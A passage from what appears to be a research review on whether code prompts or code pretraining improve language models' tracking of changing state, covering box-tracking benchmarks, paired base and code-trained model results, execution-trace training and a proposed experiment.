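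The tasks were also very hard for these models. Both methods scored zero on three groups of tasks, with 106 problems in total, so those problems couldn't show a difference between the methods. On simple arithmetic, where the models got nearly half the answers right, simulated code was only about one point ahead. The experiment makes a large general benefit from reasoning in code unlikely, but it leaves open whether a model follows a long list of changes better when it *reads* the list as code.

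In a smaller test with 350 problems, GPT-5.4 got 42.6% right with prose and 41.4% with simulated code. Claude Opus 4.6 got 49.7% right with prose and 33.1% with code if missing answers count as wrong. Its reported scores favored code, 73.4% to 52.7%, but they covered only 158 code answers and 330 prose answers, apparently because the scoring left out answers that the software couldn't read. Comparisons should use the same problems in the denominator for both formats and report how many answers were unreadable in each.

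No study published in 2026 seems to have tested the current frontier models on the same state-tracking problems in code and in prose. The StateBench evaluation of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna comes closest, because every problem exists in code and in five English formats. However, Petty and colleagues report the results by difficulty and length, not by format. Breaking them down by format, after checking the answers in the code version, would fill much of this gap.

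## Separating the prompt's format from training on code

The comparisons in the previous section kept the model the same and changed the notation of the problem. Much of the evidence for the claim that code helps tracking comes instead from experiments that keep the problem in plain English and compare models trained on different amounts of code.

If code notation improves state tracking, anyone can benefit by rewriting a prompt as code, but if the improvement comes from training on code, a user has to choose another model, and rewriting the prompt may achieve nothing. Either could be true alone, or both could be true if code prompts help only models trained on a lot of code.

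### Four cells

A two-by-two design separates the effects of the prompt's format and of training on code. It gives the same problems, in English and in code, to a base model and to a copy of it with further training on code, without running the code.

| | Problem in English | Problem in code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Code-trained model | C | D |

The effect of training is C − A, and the effect of the notation is B − A for the base model and D − C for the code-trained one. If code prompts depend on code training, D − C will be larger than B − A. With scenarios that each supply several questions, the statistical model from the previous section extends naturally:

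log-odds(correct) = a + b · trained + c · prompt + d · trained · prompt + u(scenario)

Here b is the effect of code training on English problems, c is the effect of a code prompt on the base model, and d is the extra effect of a code prompt on the code-trained model.

The studies described so far fill some of these cells, but none of them fills cell B for the task listed here:

| Study | Task | Cells |
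|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Boxes | A, C |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Boxes and exchanges of goods | C, D |
| Puerto and colleagues | Questions whose facts mostly stay fixed | C, D |
| Madaan and colleagues | ProPara | A, D |
| Dong and colleagues | bAbI | A, C, D |

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B count as code-trained here because general-purpose models are now probably trained on a lot of code. Madaan and colleagues tested all four combinations of prompt format and code training on ordering the steps of a plan, but that task involves no state changes. No study seems to have tested all four on the box problem.

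### The same model with more code

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for cells A and C. They followed up on the suspicion that training on code explained GPT-3.5's advantage over GPT-3 by comparing several pairs of open models, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, on the English box problem. Each model had to list the contents of all seven boxes. Smaller models often left out boxes or drifted from the required format, so the researchers forced every answer into the pattern "Box 0 contains ..., Box 1 contains ...". Forcing the format raised Llama 2 70B's overall accuracy from 54.95% to 62.13%, and training on code raised it by slightly more, to 69.77%.

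The table gives accuracy for the base model and then for its code-trained version. The last column averages the published results for one to seven relevant operations, weighted by the number of questions.

| Pair | No relevant operation | One | Two | Three | One or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7B | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.0 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 12.3 | 4.3 → 8.0 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 13B | 77.1 → 95.7 | 25.2 → 60.8 | 16.0 → 32.9 | 12.8 → 25.4 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
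| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 70B | 99.0 → 99.4 | 71.9 → 76.6 | 43.7 → 54.2 | 31.2 → 47.3 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 71.8 → 97.2 | 8.4 → 57.5 | 7.3 → 33.6 | 4.6 → 24.0 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
| Gemma and CodeGemma, 7B | 95.8 → 91.3 | 45.8 → 53.8 | 14.0 → 21.7 | 8.6 → 13.7 | 24.0 → 30.2 |
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The gains are clear for DeepSeek and for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters. Both 7-billion-parameter Llama models scored below the random baseline on boxes that had changed, so the rise from 5.8% to 11.2% isn't evidence of tracking. CodeGemma improved mainly with one or two operations, and neither Gemma model clearly beat the baseline with more than two.

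The 70B pair is the most informative because both models were almost perfect on boxes that hadn't changed, so both could read the problem and answer in the right form. The gap between them grew with the number of relevant operations, from 5 points with one operation to 19 with four (21.9% against 41.0%). We would expect this if the code-trained model were better at following changes. Code training also raised accuracy on unchanged boxes by 19 points at 13B and 25 points for DeepSeek, so part of those models' gain came from getting better at finding a box in the opening description and copying out its contents.

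Model size matters about as much as extra training on code. Llama 2 70B, without the extra code, got 49.2% of the questions with changes right, ahead of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama at 45.5%. The amount of code may matter too. DeepSeek-Coder, trained on 2 trillion tokens of code, nearly matched a Code Llama model almost twice its size that was trained on 500 billion. But the two families differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of code.

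### Extra maths and chat training

Training on maths mostly didn't help, which is evidence against the idea that any highly structured text teaches tracking. Mistral 7B got 28.0% of the questions with changes right, and a version with further training on 1.8 million solutions to maths problems got 19.7%. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama with further training on maths, scored 47.9% against Code Llama's 45.5%, and DeepSeek-Math scored 41.5% against DeepSeek-Coder's 38.4%.

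Alignment tuning, the training that turns a model into a cooperative assistant, helped base models, especially small ones, but lowered DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 38.4% to 33.7%. Still, the model with the best result in the study, Code Llama 70B-Instruct, had both code training and instruction tuning. It correctly answered 64.9% of questions with one or more relevant operations, while a short script would get them all right.

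Llama 2 7B gained far more from chat tuning (5.8% to 24.9%) than from 500 billion tokens of code. Chat tuning is unlikely to have taught it much about tracking the contents of boxes. More likely, the base model had trouble doing what the prompt asked. Similarly, instruction tuning improved free answers but not probability scores on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories. Code training might also help small models follow the prompt's format, since program files are full of strict patterns that a model has to continue exactly.

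Kim and colleagues concede several confounds, most of them in the maths and tuning comparisons:

- Mistral's extra maths data was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data, so its failure to help may only reflect its size.
- DeepSeek-Math's 120 billion tokens of maths are a fairer comparison, but that model had already trained on code.
- Some of the maths data was synthetic and written as instructions, while the rest was natural text. All the models with natural maths text had trained on code first, so the format of the maths and the presence of code can't be separated.
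- The developers used different methods and data for alignment tuning.

Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on hundreds of billions more tokens, so comparing the two also confounds code with the amount of training. Another 500 billion tokens of web pages might have helped too, and the study includes no model that would measure how much. Kim and colleagues cite Llama 2 among the general models whose developers customarily include code in training, so each pair compares a model trained on some code with one trained on much more.

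### Varying the share of code from the start

These problems disappear if researchers train the models themselves. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, did this with small transformers of about 374 million parameters, mixing English web text with code from GitHub. They used two kinds of mixture:

| Setting | Held constant | Share of code | Total tokens |
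|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Total amount of data | 0% to 90% | 132 billion |
| Additive | Amount of English text | 0% to 50% | 132 to 264 billion |

In the competitive setting, each token of code displaces a token of English, so worse performance may come from training on less English. In the additive setting, models trained on more code also get more training overall. To control for this, the researchers trained further models on the same larger totals with English text only. The Llama and DeepSeek pairs lack this control. For each mixture, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points.

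They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code in the training data. The figures below are the slopes, given as the predicted change in percentage points from no code to all code. No model was trained on code alone, so these changes are extrapolated from the trend.

| Task | Competitive | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences with unfamiliar structures into logical formulas (COGS-vf) | +14.7 | +16.5 |
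| Multiplication and similar sums with five-digit numbers | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| General-knowledge questions | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Rewriting English sentences in the passive | −41.6 | −26.3 |

Training on code improved results on formulas and arithmetic, and worsened them where the task depended on English grammar or facts. In the English-only controls, extra English lowered accuracy slightly on the formulas (−4.8), so the gain there does seem to come from code. Extra English also lowered accuracy on the passive sentences (−19.3), so most of the loss there in the additive setting isn't specific to code.

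On BigBench, a large collection of tasks, the clearest result was that code widened the spread of effects across tasks. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, this widening was significant (p = 0.0002), and the quarter of tasks that code helped most improved more than chance would explain (p = 0.006), but the average effect was not significant. The paper's summary, that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, goes further than these results.

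The researchers report no result on state tracking, and it isn't obvious whether code would help with it. The box problem is in English, but its formulaic sentences and strict list answers make it resemble the tasks that code helped with. Stories about people tidying a room look more like the tasks that code didn't help with. A model of 374 million parameters would probably fail the box problem however it was trained, since Llama 2 scored below the random baseline with 7 billion.

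### Training on what programs do

An ordinary program file contains instructions but rarely their results. An *execution trace* also records the value of each variable as the program runs. If training on code improves state tracking because the model has to follow variables' values, training on traces should improve it more.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested this idea with interactive Python sessions, where a user types commands and occasionally prints a variable. A short session of this kind looks like this:

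```python
>>> a, b, c = 4, 7, 1
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
1
>>> a, c = c, a
>>> print(a)
4
```

A model learning to predict the next token can reliably produce the 1 and the 4 only by following the swaps. If the session printed every variable after every command, the model would need only the last printout and the next swap.

The researchers first gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, further training on sessions with 64 commands and five variables. It handled simple swaps well when the session printed values after every command, but quickly got worse as the researchers spread the printouts up to four commands apart. It didn't learn the task when each command rearranged all the variables at once. They then trained three models of 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent model, with update strength β limited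 to 1 in one version and 2 in the other. Only the DeltaNet with β up to 2 learned to track the variables and kept tracking them in sessions longer than those in its training.

This fits the algebra of the GDN models described earlier, where β = 2 lets one update swap two rows of memory. The successful model learned to do this in a single attention head in its twelfth layer, which consistently set β close to 2. Limiting that head's range destroyed the model's accuracy, while limiting any other head had no effect.

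The result is discouraging for the idea that code teaches transformers to track state, because printed values are much rarer in ordinary program files than in these sessions. Real programs also leave out information, for example when a random number decides whether a swap happens, so a reader can only say which states are likely. But rearrangements are the hardest kind of update for a transformer, and tracking the boxes mostly requires overwriting, which transformers can learn. The experiment also tested models only on the same kind of session, so it can't show how they would do on English.

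Larger models can learn a great deal from traces if they may write out the states. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, ran about 300,000 Python functions on generated inputs, recorded over 1.5 million executions and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the records. Asked for the state after the next line of a CRUXEval program, the original model got the variable values right in 26.9% of cases and the whole state in 10.6%. After training, the figures were 97.7% and 96.3%. This carried over to the final outputs:

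| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | CRUXEval outputs correct |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8% |
| Trained to give the output directly | 49.3% |
| Trained to write all variables after each line | 78.7% |
| Trained to write only the variables that changed | 79.7% |
| Trained to replace one current state at each line | 73.3% |

In the last version, the model's input is only the current state and the program, as in the recurrent update from the first section. This version did slightly worse on these short functions but better on long runs, where the full history becomes unmanageable. It succeeded on some runs of up to 14,000 steps.

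These results all concern tracking in code, so testing whether traces teach tracking in general would require other kinds of tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a large model narrate program runs in English, including answers to questions about how a particular variable changed, and trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the 2.6 million narrations. They then tested the models on 20 benchmarks in maths, code, logic and algorithms.

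With this training, Llama 3.1 8B's average over nine maths benchmarks rose from 57.4% to 64.8%, but the comparison was with the raw base model, which may just be bad at answering questions. When both versions also had general instruction training, the gain on a slightly different set of maths benchmarks shrank to 2.4 points (60.0% to 62.4%). Some scores fell, including one on graph problems from 44.5% to 39.2%. The large gains on GraphInstruct and CLRS aren't evidence of transfer, because the researchers made training data with those benchmarks' own generators. Qwen 2.5 Coder, which was already trained on code, still gained on most benchmarks, for example from 74.3% to 80.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This is the clearest sign of an effect beyond that of ordinary code.

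None of the 20 benchmarks tests entity tracking in English, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on traces and then tested it on that task. Rahmani, reviewing earlier work, notes that adding traces to training has had mixed benefits for reasoning about code itself, and that traces may be more useful when a model writes them while solving a problem than as general training material.

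Several groups also doubt that raw traces would transfer well to prose. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has a model translate traces into ordinary written reasoning, because raw traces may hinder generalisation and make a model forget other skills. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) does the same for about 30 million functions, partly because an English explanation can summarise a long loop and give the purpose of each step. Chen and colleagues originally kept the final states in a structured data format, but switched to English after that format caused malformed answers on other tasks. If these researchers are right, a model that learns to track variables in one notation won't automatically do so in another.

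### How much code has a "text" model seen?

Drożdż and Heilbron's results seem to contradict the idea that tracking needs code. Pythia models with 410 million or more parameters matched people on short stories, with no specialised code training. Kim and colleagues had found good tracking only in models of at least 7 billion parameters with extensive code training, or in much larger ones.

But Pythia's training data included code. *Pythia* (2023) reports training the models on the Pile, a collection of English-language datasets with about 300 billion tokens. *The Pile* (2021) lists 95 GiB from the code-sharing site GitHub, or 7.59% of the collection by size. If code and prose take roughly the same number of tokens per byte, that is about 23 billion tokens of code. Other parts of the collection probably contain some code too.

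This is a small amount compared with the 500 billion tokens behind Code Llama. The Pythia results are good evidence that simple tracking doesn't require code on that scale, though they can't show that it requires none. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge this and point out that OLMo 2, the other family whose growth they studied, also trained on code. They suggest that code may matter more for program-like tests such as the boxes than for understanding stories, but the easier scoring of the stories could also explain the difference.

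The 2024 models from Petty and colleagues could help settle this. They are almost the same size as the Pythia model that matched people, and those with 0% code trained only on web text filtered to remove code. Scoring the two endings of each story with these models, from 0% code to 90%, would show whether tracking appears without code and whether it improves as the share of code grows. Some code will have slipped through the filters, but far less than Pythia's training data contains.

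### Does code teach models to remember values?

Kim and Schuster's explanation is that writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. A program might set `count = 0` near the top, change it inside a loop and test `if count > 3` forty lines later. To continue such a program, a model has to connect lines that are far apart.

Predicting code often doesn't require tracking exact values, however. To predict that `count` appears in the test, the model has to know that the variable exists, what it is for and that it holds a number, but not that the number is currently 4. Exact values matter mainly where the file states them, as in `assert count == 4` or a comment that gives the expected output. Before it trained on traces, Llama 3.1 8B had 26.9% accuracy on variable values, which also suggests that training on ordinary code doesn't teach exact values very well, though the unfamiliar question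 format may have lowered the score.

Tang and colleagues' analysis of Code Llama 13B, a code-trained model, points the same way. They detected no running record of the boxes inside the model. When they traced which attention heads produced the answer, they found that the model retrieved an object added by a "put" sentence through much the same kind of look-up as an object in the opening description. Code training may therefore have made the look-up more reliable without teaching the model to update a state. This would explain why Code Llama 13B also improved so much on boxes that never changed. It fits the 70B pair less well, because their gap was widest for boxes with several changes, unless code training improved how the model combines many look-ups.

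Tang and colleagues didn't examine Llama 2 13B, the base model of CodeLlama 13B. Running the same probes and tracing on both models would show what the additional training on code changed.

The explanation also makes a prediction that a training experiment could check. Suppose that researchers take a large set of programs and rewrite each one so that no variable ever changes:

| Original | Rewritten |
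|---|---|
| `x = 4` | `x1 = 4` |
| `x = x + 5` | `x2 = x1 + 5` |
| `print(x)` | `print(x2)` |

Both versions compute the same thing and have almost the same syntax, but in the rewritten one each name keeps a single value. They could then train copies of one base model further, one on the original programs, one on the rewritten programs and one on the same amount of English text, and test each on the English box problem. If the benefit comes from following changes in variables, the model trained on the originals should do best, and its lead should grow with the number of relevant operations. If both code-trained models improve equally, the benefit comes from something else about code, such as its strict patterns or long-distance references. If the model trained on extra English does as well as either, the gains Kim and colleagues found may have come from additional training of any kind.
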